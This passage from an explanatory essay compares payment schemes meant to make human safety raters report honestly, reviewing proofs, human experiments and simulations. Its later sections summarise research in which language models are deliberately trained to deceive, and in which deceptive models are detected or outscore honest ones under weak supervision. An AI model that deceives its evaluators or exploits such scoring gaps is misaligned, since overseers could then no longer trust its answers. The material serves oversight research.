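Bayesian markets, which Aurélien Baillon proposed in 2017, turn the forecast into a trade. The developer sets a random price for a contract that pays $1 times the share of raters who flag an item. Raters who flag the item may buy the contract at that price, and raters who say "safe" may sell it. All trades are with the developer, and they go ahead only if most potential buyers want to buy and most potential sellers want to sell.

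Suppose the price is 20 cents. A rater who saw harm values the contract at 30.7 cents and gains by buying it. One who saw nothing values it at 10.8 cents and gains by selling. At 5 cents, a rater who saw nothing might want to pose as a flagger to buy cheaply, but honest sellers won't sell at that price, so no trade happens. Only prices between 10.8 and 30.7 cents produce trades. The developer doesn't need to know the prior, but the raters have to share one.

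Peer betting, the scheme by Baillon and colleagues described earlier, replaces the random price with the flag rate that everyone expects. If the rater's effort costs *c* and the developer pays π dollars times the difference between the actual and expected rates, reading and betting honestly is an equilibrium when

c / π < m × (m₁ − m) + (1 − m) × (m − m₀)

where *m* is the announced rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the rates a rater expects after seeing harm and after seeing none. In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.135 × 0.172 + 0.865 × 0.027, or 0.0466. This is the same figure as for Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, because in both schemes a flag earns the gap between the flag rate on this item and the average rate. Peer betting gets the average from the developer's announcement instead of from reports on other items.

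The bets are also worth less when some raters don't try. If a fraction *T* of raters flag at random at the announced rate, everyone else's gain from reading shrinks by that fraction. If half the raters guessed, the developer would have to double π to restore that gain.

Baillon and colleagues also allow for raters who find one answer embarrassing, such as a flag that reflects badly on a colleague's work. A rater who has read the item and seen harm still flags it if her embarrassment, valued in money, is less than 2π(m₁ − m) plus her discomfort about lying. When π is $10.74, enough to cover the effort of reading, 2π(m₁ − m) is about $3.70. A rater who expects to be embarrassed also gains less from reading, so π has to be higher to keep her working.

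If all the raters of an item give the same answer, the developer cancels their bets. This removes the reward when every rater flags everything or follows the same keyword. But a few dissenters restore the reward. If 95 of 100 raters flag an item because it contains the keyword, each of those 95 earns 81.5 cents per dollar of π.

### Checking a random share of items

The alternative to all of these is to check some reports against a trusted reviewer and pay a fixed amount for the rest. The checks have to be unpredictable. Paying for accuracy on checked items would reward raters for not reading. In the running example, with a perfectly accurate reviewer, a careful rater agrees with the verdict 89.5% of the time, while one who says "safe" to everything agrees 95% of the time.

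Gao and colleagues avoid this by adapting Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction. A rater gains a unit if her report matches the reviewer's verdict on the checked item, and loses one if her report on a randomly chosen item of hers matches the verdict on a different checked item. Constant answers now average zero and careful reading earns 0.895 − 0.8285 = 0.0665 of a unit. If the developer checks each item with probability *p*, reading is worthwhile when

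p × 0.0665 × unit > cost of effort

For 50 cents of effort, the developer has to check at least 7.5% of items with a $100 unit and 38% with a $20 unit. These minimums hold regardless of how the other raters behave, because no rater's pay depends on them.

Gao and colleagues found that using a peer-based scheme to pay for unchecked items doesn't reduce the number of checks needed. Their result covers schemes that don't require the developer to know the prior. Suppose the developer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment on unchecked items, also with a $100 unit, and all the raters follow the 15% keyword. A rater who starts reading honestly loses an average of $25.50 on each unchecked item. She earns more overall only if the developer checks more than about 81% of items.

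The developer could leave the cue equilibrium in place and only try to make honesty pay better for the group, but it would still have to check about 78% of items. The general proof shows that both breaking up the cue equilibrium and making honesty pay more than it take at least as many checks as fixed pay does. This is because following the cue pays at least as much as honesty on unchecked items and takes no effort.

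The argument assumes that the reviewer is unbiased, even if sometimes mistaken, and that careful reading predicts the verdict better than any free cue does, by enough to justify the effort. Otherwise no number of checks will help. It also assumes that there is a free cue all raters can see. Gao and colleagues think one nearly always exists, since raters could base their answers on something as arbitrary as an item's name, but this doesn't establish whether raters would actually coordinate on such a cue.

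The choice of scheme also depends on the developer's goal. Gao and colleagues require honesty to be either the only equilibrium or at least as good for every rater as any other equilibrium. If a developer only needs honesty to be one of several equilibria, it can use a peer-based scheme without checks.

Dasgupta and Ghosh disagree with Gao and colleagues. They call random checking very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate raters, and they prove that their own scheme has essentially one equilibrium, the honest one, if each item has even a tiny chance of going to a trusted rater. Under their assumptions, the other equilibria pay so little that this small chance of a check is enough to eliminate them. It is not enough when raters can coordinate on a keyword, because the resulting equilibrium pays well. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether raters have a cue they could share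 and how large a payment the developer can attach to one checked item. Gao and colleagues' assumption that such a cue exists seems more realistic for long chatbot conversations, which are full of recognisable topics and phrases.

Gao and colleagues describe a compromise by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges raters in a tree. Trusted reviewers check the raters at the top, and the developer pays each lower layer for agreeing with the layer above. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, the next layer does best by being honest too, and so on down. Relatively few checks are therefore enough to make honesty the only equilibrium. Raters have to know which layer they are in, and the proof also assumes that they have only one signal to report.

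### The schemes side by side

The table compares these schemes with target betting. "Lottery tickets" means that risk-averse raters may misreport unless the developer converts the payments into chances to win a fixed prize.

| Scheme | Reports asked of each rater | Belief assumptions | Number of items | Answer types | Other equilibria | Risk-averse raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target betting | One bet | Each rater has the same prior for every item; signal assortment | Two or more similar items | Yes or no | None with an outside score; otherwise constant answers and shared cues can pay more | Honest without changes |
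| Peer prediction | Answer | Common prior, known to the developer | One | Any number | Constant answers can pay more | Lottery tickets |
| Bayesian truth serum | Answer and forecast | Common prior, unknown to the developer | One, with many raters | Any number | Constant answers average zero | Lottery tickets, after capping the score |
| Three-rater truth serum | Answer and forecast | Common prior, unknown to the developer | One | Yes or no | Constant answers earn the maximum | Lottery tickets |
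| Choice matching | Answer and forecast | Same signal, same beliefs; different signals, different beliefs | One, with several raters | Any number | Constant answers can pay more | Lottery tickets |
| Forecasts before and after reading | Two forecasts | Priors may differ | One | Yes or no | Constant answers can pay more | Lottery tickets |
| Square root rule | Answer | Interchangeable raters; no agreed figures needed | Many in total, as few as one per rater | Any number | Constant answers pay less; shared cues can pay more | Lottery tickets |
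| Agreement minus expected agreement | Answer | Same prior for every item; raters better than chance | Two or more per rater | Yes or no | Constant answers average zero; shared cues can pay more | Lottery tickets |
| Shnayder and colleagues' version | Answer | Developer knows or estimates which answers occur together | Two or more per rater, many for estimates | Any number | As above, and blurred answers can tie with honesty | Lottery tickets |
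| Bayesian markets | Answer and trading decision | Common prior, unknown to the developer | One, with many raters | Yes or no | Constant answers lead to no trades | Lottery tickets |
| Peer betting | Answer, which is also the bet | Shared expectation of the flag rate, known to the developer | One, with many raters | Yes or no | Constant answers earn zero; nearly unanimous cues can pay more | Lottery tickets |
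| Random checks with fixed pay | Answer | Careful reading predicts the trusted verdict better than free cues do | Two or more per rater | Any number | None, if checks are frequent enough | Lottery tickets |

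## Experiments with paid people

Even when honest reporting provably pays best, people may not notice, or may not change what they do for a few pence an item. Baillon and colleagues ran two experiments on peer betting, which is like target betting but uses an announced price instead of the random item. People did more work under peer betting than for a flat fee. In another experiment, however, showing people the exact payments of a theoretically sound scheme nearly doubled the rate of false reports.

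### Effort, honesty and accuracy

A payment scheme can change how often raters read the items (effort), how often they report what they concluded (honesty) and how often their reports are right (accuracy). A scheme that improves one of these may not improve the others. When harm is rare, a rater who answers "safe" without reading can be right more often than a careful and honest one, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would prefer the rater who didn't read the items.

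Honesty is the hardest of the three to measure, because the experimenter has to know what the participant privately concluded. In the laboratory, experimenters usually solve this by showing the participant something to report, such as a coloured ball, so they can detect every lie. But recognising a colour takes no judgement, so these experiments leave out much of what makes safety rating difficult.

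### Peer betting and effort

In the first study by Baillon and colleagues, 210 American students on the recruitment site Prolific each saw ten pairs of virtual boxes. Each box held 100 balls, some yellow and some blue. In one pair, the left box had more than 60 yellow balls and the right box had more than 40 blue ones. A coin flip chose one box in each pair as the "actual" box, and participants had to guess which one. They could first see a ball drawn from the actual box if they correctly counted the zeros in a grid of zeros and ones. Counting represents the work of reading an item, and the ball represents the signal a rater gets from reading it.

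Everyone received £3.25, and the three groups differed in what they could earn on top:

- The flat-fee group earned nothing more.
- The accuracy group gained 20p for each right box and lost 20p for each wrong one.
- The peer betting group gained or lost the difference between a box's announced price and the percentage of other participants who picked it. If the left box had a price of 60 and 82% picked it, choosing it earned 22p and choosing the other box lost 22p.

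Baillon and colleagues set the stakes so that a right answer was worth about 20p on average in both of the last two groups.

Compared with the flat fee, accuracy pay raised the share of tasks on which people did the counting by 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 33. Peer betting raised it by 16 points, with an interval of 5 to 27, or by 14 points after adjusting for things like age and sex. Peer betting therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of accuracy pay, and its payments didn't depend on knowing which box was right. The interval for peer betting is wide, though, so its true effect could be much smaller.

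Peer betting may have done less well than accuracy pay because, as the previous section explained, its bets are worth less when other people don't try. If the left box in the example has 80 yellow balls and the right box has 60 blue ones, seeing a ball raises a participant's chance of picking the right box from 50% to 70%, which is worth 8p under accuracy pay. Under peer betting, it is also worth 8p if everyone else draws a ball and picks the box it suggests, but only 6p if a quarter of the others guess.

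The same example shows that more effort can improve accuracy only slightly. If 16 more people in every 100 do the counting, and each becomes 20 percentage points more likely to be right, those 100 people give only about three more right answers.

The study provides almost no evidence on whether peer betting makes people honest. Participants who saw a ball typically picked the box it pointed to, and those paid a flat fee did so just as often. As Baillon and colleagues acknowledge, people had hardly any reason to pick a different box.

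Counting zeros is tedious but not upsetting. A rater who skips a graphic conversation about self-harm avoids distress as well as saving time, so the payment has to make up for both. Experiments can also miss the people most likely to skip such material. For the red-teaming experiments in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) recruited only people who had said they were willing to see harmful or upsetting content.

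Many of the students also did the counting for a flat fee. A developer can't assume that contractors who rate hundreds of items a week would do the same, and adding a bet could affect them more or less than it did the students.

### Whether participants found a way to coordinate

Under peer betting, as in the betting game described earlier, people can follow strategies that reveal nothing about the items. The first study gives a little evidence on whether they do. Participants who skipped the counting could, for instance, have settled on the left box, which always had more of the yellow balls. Instead, the percentage who picked it was close to its price, so when the price was 60, about 60% of them picked left.

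Baillon and colleagues point out that this matches one of their equilibria, in which people who make no effort match their guesses to the announced rate. But participants on the flat fee who skipped the counting did much the same, although they had nothing to gain from it. The pattern may be a habit of spreading guesses according to the odds, so it is weak evidence that people reasoned their way to an equilibrium. Participants also did not swap the meanings of the two answers, as people do in another of the equilibria.

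These results should give developers little reassurance, because the participants spent only about nine minutes on ten pairs of boxes, which is little time to discover a shared strategy. Contractors who rate similar conversations for months and can compare notes have a far better chance of discovering that flagging a certain keyword raises their pay.

### Admitting something awkward

In their second study, Baillon and colleagues asked questions that people might prefer not to answer honestly. In October and November 2020, students living in the UK answered "true" or "false" to eight statements about whether they had recently been in situations that broke Covid-19 guidance, such as having shared a lift in the last seven days or stood too close to someone in a queue. The first prices came from an initial survey of 50 people, and another 642 people took part over the next two weeks.

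One group was paid a flat £1.75. A second was paid the same fee and saw what percentage had answered "true" the week before. The peer betting group also saw those percentages, but was paid 75p plus a £1 bonus that grew or shrank with their bets. The second group is a useful control because seeing last week's percentages might change people's answers even without bets.

When the statements said "at least once", peer betting raised the share of "true" answers by 10 or 11 percentage points in the first week and by 8 or 9 in the second, compared with the plain flat fee. The unadjusted 95% confidence intervals were 5 to 17 points and 1 to 15 points, respectively. Showing last week's figures had no clear effect by itself. About 160 people across all three groups answered this version each week.

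Nobody knows what the participants had done, so the results can't confirm the obvious explanation, that the bets made people more honest. The first week's prices came from a survey that paid a flat fee, and participants might have expected the bets to draw out more admissions than that survey had. In that case, "true" was the better bet even for people who had followed the guidance. The second week is more convincing because its prices came from the previous week's peer betting group.

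It is also unclear whether people became more willing to admit things or tried harder to remember them. In the first week, the peer betting group took about 2.6 seconds longer per answer than the flat-fee group, which took just over six seconds. In the second week, the betting group took no longer than people who saw the previous week's figures without betting. Baillon and colleagues conclude that response times are too noisy to show which explanation is right.

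Peer betting had no effect when the statements said "at least twice". Baillon and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to blame others for something that has happened twice, so admitting it is more embarrassing. If they are right, small bets can overcome slight discomfort but not much more. A safety rater may feel much more discomfort than that when they have to flag a colleague's work or contradict a supervisor who has called a model safe.

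The study also avoided rare answers. Baillon and colleagues dropped a ninth statement because only 2% of people had said it was true of them. They also decided against an "at least three times" version, because hardly anyone had answered "true" and a few such answers could have pushed the rate of "true" answers above the price. At a price of 2%, someone who answers "true" can lose at most 2p and may gain much more if a few others do the same. Flags in safety ratings are often this rare. Target betting is partly protected, because careless flags raise the random item's score as much as they raise the score of the rater's own item.

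Baillon and colleagues studied only students because their theory assumes that everyone is equally likely to have had the experience in question. Raters with conflicting ideas of harm break that assumption even when they read the same item, so it is hard to say much about contested judgements from this sample.

### Surveys that ask people to trust the formula

Several survey experiments have used the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for an answer and a forecast of other people's answers. According to Baillon and colleagues, the researchers told participants that honesty was in their interest and pointed them to Prelec's paper in *Science*, but didn't explain how the scoring worked. Baillon and colleagues call this the "intimidation method".

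The reported results for truth serum incentives are favourable. A 2022 health survey by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic found that the incentives made people take longer to answer. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) describes a comparison in which truth serum ratings of products converged to the same values as ordinary ratings, but faster and with far less variance.

Longer answers suggest more effort. Less variance is harder to interpret, because ratings vary less when people rate more carefully, but also when they report what they expect others to say, which the truth serum is supposed to prevent. When psychiatrists disagree about a reply because they hold different clinical philosophies, a developer may want to see the disagreement, and a scheme that reduced it could make the ratings less useful.

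These surveys also can't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the announcement. People who are told only that honest answers earn more have the same reason to be honest whether the payments are set by Prelec's formula or at random. The announcement alone may be enough for a survey people take once, but contractors see their pay every week and can work out which answers earn more.

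Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2016), in *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks*, argue that most schemes have had little success in practice because ordinary people can't follow them. Their square root rule is easier to describe. A rater is paid only if her answer matches a peer's, and matches on rarer answers pay more. They tested how well people understood the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for money. Workers behaved truthfully more often under this rule than under a leading rival scheme (p = 0.02).

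A p-value of 0.02 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in 50 if the two schemes worked equally well. It doesn't measure how large the difference was. The experiment tested whether workers were honest, or at least whether they chose the answer they should choose under the theory. It didn't test whether they would make the effort to read a long conversation. The square root rule did better than a rival scheme, but that doesn't show it would do better than flat pay, which is even simpler and gives nobody a reason to lie.

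### When people see the numbers

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining a scheme better to people who can't follow it can backfire. They studied the binarized scoring rule, which is essentially the Brier rule paid in "lottery tickets". Most of the schemes in the previous section need these tickets to keep cautious raters honest.

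In one experiment, undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh read the chance, such as two in ten, that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one. They then had to state that same chance. A participant who stated a probability *q* for the red urn won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn was red, and with probability 1 − *q*² if it was blue. Stating the true number gives the best overall chance of winning.

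Every group heard that honest reporting would maximise their chance of winning, but the groups differed in what else they learned about the payments. Each group had 60 participants, except the one with the calculator, which had 59. Each participant did the task ten times.

| What participants learned about the payments | False reports overall | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
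| Only that honesty gives the best chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Also the exact chances of winning for any answer they considered | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Also a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Of the participants who saw the exact chances, 85% gave at least one false report, compared with half of those who heard only that honesty was best. Most of the extra false reports were shifted towards 50%. When the true chance was not 50%, participants who saw the exact chances shifted their answer towards 50% in 28.3% of cases, compared with 5.8% for those who didn't see them.

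Confusion about the task can't explain the difference, since the less informed group did the task better. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain it either, because participants who disliked risk were no more likely to misreport.

Danz and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Some people find it hard to combine the two chances of winning into an overall chance. Others may prefer a decent chance whichever urn comes up, which they can get by stating a probability closer to 50%, with little effect on their overall chance. If the true chance of red is 80%, stating 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%. Several participants explained afterwards that they had stayed at or near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

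This kind of shading could be very damaging for rare harms. Suppose a rater thinks an item has a 5% chance of being harmful but reports 15%. If the item turns out to be harmful, her chance of winning rises from 9.75% to 27.75%. If it is harmless, her chance falls only from 99.75% to 97.75%. Tripling the reported risk therefore lowers her overall chance of winning by just one percentage point.

Keeping the numbers secret may not work for long. In another group, 60 people began without the numbers, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that each of their answers had given them. They misreported 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds, the same rate as people who never saw the numbers, and 34.2% of the time in the last two. Safety raters who receive detailed pay statements would get similar feedback on their answers.

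The problem also appeared later in the task, when participants saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and had to update their estimates rather than just repeat a number. When the correct estimate was close to neither 50% nor certainty, participants who saw the payment numbers answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who didn't.

Danz and colleagues also ran an online version of a well-known study of gender and competition, in which students added up numbers and estimated their chance of having come first in a group of four. Women's estimates were 15 percentage points lower than those of men who had performed equally well when students didn't see the payment numbers, but only 4 points lower, which was not statistically significant, when they did. A developer comparing two models could similarly underestimate the difference between them. If a third of all risk estimates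 drift to the same middle value, a true difference of 15 points looks like 10.

A scheme that in theory pays people most for honesty may therefore fail to make them honest. Danz and colleagues propose two minimum tests of what they call behavioural incentive compatibility. First, people should report more honestly when they know the incentives than when they don't. Second, most people should choose the theoretically best option when they see only the payments and aren't asked about their beliefs.

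The binarized scoring rule fails both tests. In the second test, 162 people chose among 11 pairs of lottery tickets, knowing that the red ticket had a 20% or 30% chance of being the one that counted. Most didn't choose the best pair. When the chance was 20%, about half chose a pair closer to the middle. The ordinary Brier rule, which pays in money, also fails the first test. Under that rule, 39.2% of reports were false among people who saw the numbers, compared with 25.6% among those who didn't.

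### Would a choice between two bets do better?

Danz and colleagues suggest that experimenters might do better with less precise questions and a clearer penalty for wrong answers. One option is to ask people which outcome is most likely and pay them if it happens. Some indirect evidence supports this. The original gender study paid students $1 for correctly guessing their rank, and its results resembled those of the group that didn't see the numbers. However, this approach would fail for rare harm, for the same reason as matching pay.

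They also suggest asking only whether a belief is above some cutoff, such as 30%. Target betting is very similar, but its cutoff is the random item's chance of winning.

Target betting probably avoids the particular problem that Danz and colleagues found, because it has no middle option for raters to drift towards. A false report can also lower a rater's chance of winning by more than it would under the method they studied. In the 5% pool, a rater who saw harm lowers her chance by 23 percentage points if she reports "safe". But a rater who saw nothing wrong loses only 3.6 points by flagging the item, and a slight preference for betting on the item she has read could outweigh that.

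Target betting might also fail in a way that the binarized scoring rule can't, because raters may take "I bet on this item" to mean "I expect this item to get a high score". A rater who saw harm in the 5% pool doesn't expect a high score, because her item will probably lose. If she misunderstands the choice this way, she will bet on the random item and the developer will miss her warning. To bet honestly, she has to compare two unlikely events without a table of probabilities. She could avoid the problem by trusting the developer's statement that honest betting pays best, but she would then be relying on that statement, as participants in the truth serum surveys did.

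The two tests by Danz and colleagues could show whether this happens. For the first, an experimenter could give participants signals with known error rates and tell everyone that honest betting gives the best chance of winning. Half of the participants would also see each bet's chance of winning. If that half bet honestly less often than the others, target betting fails the test.

The second test needs some adaptation, because an experimenter would learn more from describing the pool, the panel and the signal, and seeing whether people can work out which bet is better, than from printing each bet's chance of winning. Real raters won't have those numbers, since they depend on each rater's own beliefs. If the experimenter does print them, target betting should pass easily, because almost anyone would take a 28.5% chance of a prize over a 5.5% chance of the same prize.

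An experiment on target betting would have to keep harmful items rare. If 20% of the pool is harmful, a rater who saw harm expects her own item to win, so she will bet on it even if she misunderstands the choice. Target betting could therefore look successful in that pool and still fail in one where 5% of items are harmful.

However, the experiment is expensive when harm is rare. In the 5% pool, a participant who reads ten items gets an average of 1.35 "harmful" signals. Two groups of 70 people would get about 95 such signals each, enough to estimate the difference in honesty between the groups only to within about 14 percentage points. Narrowing this to 5 points would take roughly 570 people per group, and more if each person's answers tend to be alike.

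Coloured balls would be enough for these tests, but they can't show how people bet on real text. An experimenter could combine real text with a known signal by controlling what participants know. For example, the experimenter could show people a reply containing a coded slur and give only some of them a note explaining the word. The experimenter could also vary whether participants believe the panel has seen the note. If those who have read the note flag the reply only when they think the panel has read the note too, they are predicting the panel and withholding what they know.

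## Simulations and tests with language models as raters

Experiments with people need many participants when harm is rare, and the experimenter usually doesn't know what each participant privately concluded. A computer simulation avoids both problems. The experimenter chooses the true answer for every item, sets how careful, biased and honest each simulated rater is, and calculates what a scheme would pay them. But simulated raters can only behave in ways the experimenter thought of. Tests with language models fall between the two methods, because the models read real text and make mistakes that nobody programmed, but the experimenter can still instruct some of them to lie.

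### Pay that matches the quality of the work

Proofs about payment schemes mostly concern average pay. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, ask whether the amount a rater actually receives reflects the quality of her reports, a property they call measurement integrity. They point out that a student who has earned a B hasn't been graded fairly if she gets an A with 80% probability and an F with 20%. A scheme has a weak form of measurement integrity if its payments separate better raters from worse ones, and a stronger form if they rank raters correctly or show how far apart they are.

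Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes of 500 students who each grade four classmates' submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. Some students tend to grade too high or too low, and those who make more effort have smaller random errors. All students report honestly at this stage, so any mismatch between pay and accuracy comes from the payment scheme. They then repeated the analysis with real peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

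The best and simplest measure pays students more the closer their grades are to the average grade for the same submission. Over longer simulated semesters, its payments tracked accuracy almost perfectly. Most schemes with better theoretical guarantees did worse than plain matching pay. These included one that pays more for matching on rare answers and one equivalent to Shnayder and colleagues' scheme.

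Two schemes were exceptions. They first estimate each grader's bias and reliability from a statistical model of grading, then reward two students for giving grades that are more likely to occur together on the same submission than on different ones. They did better than matching pay in most of the simulations. In the real data, their results were too close to those of matching pay to rank the schemes. Some of the "true" grades in that data came from an algorithm that used peer grades, which may have favoured schemes that pay for agreement.

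Next, Burrell and Schoenebeck checked whether students could gain by misreporting. In a simulated class of 100, they had between 10 and 90 students follow some strategy, switched one honest student to it, and recorded how far she moved up the pay ranking. The simple schemes that had measured quality best were easy to exploit. A student could reliably gain by hedging, or moving the grade she gave halfway towards the class average. The equivalent for a safety rater would be toning down an unusual verdict.

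Under one of the two statistical schemes, switching to any of the strategies almost never raised a student's average reward. The other was nearly as robust, but giving everyone a 10 earned a high reward once most of the class did it. Burrell and Schoenebeck conclude that the two properties trade off, and that adding a statistical model can improve both. They also found that a scheme's theoretical guarantees did not reliably predict how well it resisted these strategies.

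Some of these results may not apply to safety raters. Contractors may rate hundreds of items a week, but the students graded only a few submissions each, which made it hard for the schemes to estimate how common each answer was. The simulation also left out cues that all graders could share. It fixed each student's effort in advance, so it can't show which scheme would make people work harder.

Burrell and Schoenebeck didn't test target betting, but the running example suggests that it has low measurement integrity. In the 5% pool, a careful rater wins 8.6% of her bets and one who never reads the items wins 5.5%. Each would need to bet on about 370 items for the careful rater to have a 95% chance of winning more bets. In the pool where 20% of items are harmful, about 90 items would be enough. If the developer settles only one bet in ten, both item counts rise more than tenfold.

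The fixed prize that keeps cautious raters honest is partly why winnings are a noisy measure of quality, because a slightly better rater has only a slightly better chance of winning. Paying in lottery tickets adds the same kind of noise to other schemes. A developer that uses target betting therefore shouldn't dismiss raters for a week of poor winnings.

### Paying for written reviews

A developer may want raters to explain their verdicts. Peer prediction needs to know how likely each possible report is, which is manageable for "harmful" and "not harmful" but not for paragraphs of text. Lu, Xu and colleagues, in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to fill this gap. The model reads one person's review and calculates how likely a second person's review is, a few letters or a word at a time. The first reviewer's score is

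log P(peer's review | her review)

This is Miller and colleagues' original scheme, except that the language model replaces the developer's knowledge of the prior. Honest and careful reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's predictions are close to the true probabilities. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

One review can also help predict another for superficial reasons, such as a similar writing style. Lu and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite both reviews in a standard format that keeps only the judgements. In a second version, they also give the predicting model the abstract of the paper under review, so a reviewer who merely repeats the abstract does not improve the prediction.

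They used language models from 2023 to test the scheme on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine learning conference, and on about 198,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. In each comparison, they replaced a human review with something that should be worse and checked whether the replacement predicted another person's review less well. The table shows how often the original review scored higher.

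| Replacement for the original review | ICLR | Yelp | ICLR, with the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review of a different paper or restaurant | 85% | 67% | Not tested |
| The same review without every other judgement | 83% | 51% | Not tested |
| The same review without every other sentence | 62% | 55% | Not tested |
| A review by GPT-3.5 | 71% | Not tested | 76% |
| A review by GPT-4 | 56% | Not tested | 66% |

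On average, human reviews scored highest, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's, so the scores separated three levels of quality. Individual scores were much less reliable. Without the abstract, a GPT-4 review scored at least as high as the human one 44% of the time. Judging by the averages and spread that Lu and colleagues report, a person would need to write about 135 reviews to have a 95% chance of out-earning someone who submitted GPT-4's reviews of the same papers. With the abstract, about 20 would be enough.

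These comparisons assume that the human reviews really were better. A person always wrote the second review, so GPT-4 may have lost points for discussing different things from human reviewers, even if its comments were just as useful. Newer models might also score differently. Lu and colleagues didn't pay anyone according to the scores or test deliberate attempts to manipulate them.

Lu and colleagues suspect that the scheme did worse on Yelp because those reviews are shorter and more varied. A rater's two-sentence explanation of a flag is probably more like a Yelp review than a conference review. For safety ratings, a chatbot's assessment of the item could take the place of the abstract, much as in Zhang and colleagues' chatbot adjustment.

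### Weak models that judge stronger ones

Language models can also take the place of the people whose reports are scored. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train models that may be too capable for anyone to check. Several models answer the same question, and each round of scoring involves three roles:

- The source is the model under evaluation.
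- The target is another model that has answered the question.
- The expert is a separate model, often much smaller, that predicts the target's answer before and after it reads the source's answer.

The source's score for the round is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Each model serves as the source in turn, and its final score is an average over all targets and experts. The score is positive when the source's answer makes the target's answer less surprising.

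In the running example, an expert that knows the pool gives a 13.5% probability that the target will flag the item, which rises to 30.7% once the expert knows that the source has flagged it. A source that flags scores 0.82 if the target flags too and −0.22 if the target says "safe". A source that saw harm can expect an average score of 0.10 for flagging and −0.05 for saying "safe".

Qiu and colleagues prove that when all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. Even if priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough models and experts drawn from the same varied population. The proofs don't cover collusion.

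In the training experiment, they first taught a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to deceive, using 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage by training it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers, and training on its verdicts, worked less well.

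A second set of experiments compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. Direct judging did worse than chance when the deceptive models were between 5 and 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction scores separated honest from deceptive models better as the size gap widened, and still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer by itself, so it relies heavily on the source. Its predictions therefore improve a lot when the source is honest and get much worse when the source is deceptive.

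The advantage of weak experts varied. Across 36 combinations of expert and participants, the share of questions on which the honest copy outscored the deceptive one ranged from 44% to 81%. One of the best results came from an expert larger than the models it was scoring.

Telling honest models from deceptive ones is also easier than telling right answers from wrong ones. The next table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

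| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, which can shrink a correlation but can't make it negative. Wrong answers may have scored higher because a capable expert already predicts the right answer, so seeing it adds little, whereas seeing an unusual mistake helps it predict the answers of other models that make the same mistake.

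The scores matched accuracy better when Qiu and colleagues averaged the scores and accuracy by subject, with an overall correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The question of whether a reply could hurt a vulnerable user seems closer to the humanities than to mathematics, so these results give little reason to expect the method to work well for safety ratings.

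It can also fail when too many participants lie. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models outscored the honest ones once they made up half the group. The method worked better with a 360-million-parameter expert, although the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Even then, a deceptive model would on average have raised its own score by switching to honesty. The scores could therefore still give a model an incentive to be honest, even in a group where they were a poor guide to which models were honest.

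### Two smaller tests of incentives

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, have several different language models judge whether another model's answers are correct. They split a batch of at least four answers into two halves and count how often each pair of judges gave each combination of verdicts. For each half, they calculate

(both said "correct") × (both said "incorrect") − (only the first said "correct") × (only the second said "correct")

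A judge's payment is the product of the two results, summed over its partners. A partner that always gives the same verdict adds nothing, because both results are zero. Each judge gradually shifts towards verdicts that earn more, and the answering model learns from the majority verdict. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

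Chen and colleagues prove that honesty maximises a judge's expected payment whatever the other judges do. But they also keep each judge close to a starting policy, such as honest reporting, so the judges never have to discover honesty on their own. The payment would be hard to use with people when harm is rare. For two raters in the 5% pool who share four items, it is zero more than 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe the payment as never negative, but that is true only on average. It is −1 when each rater flags one item in each half, and they flag the same item in one half but different items in the other.

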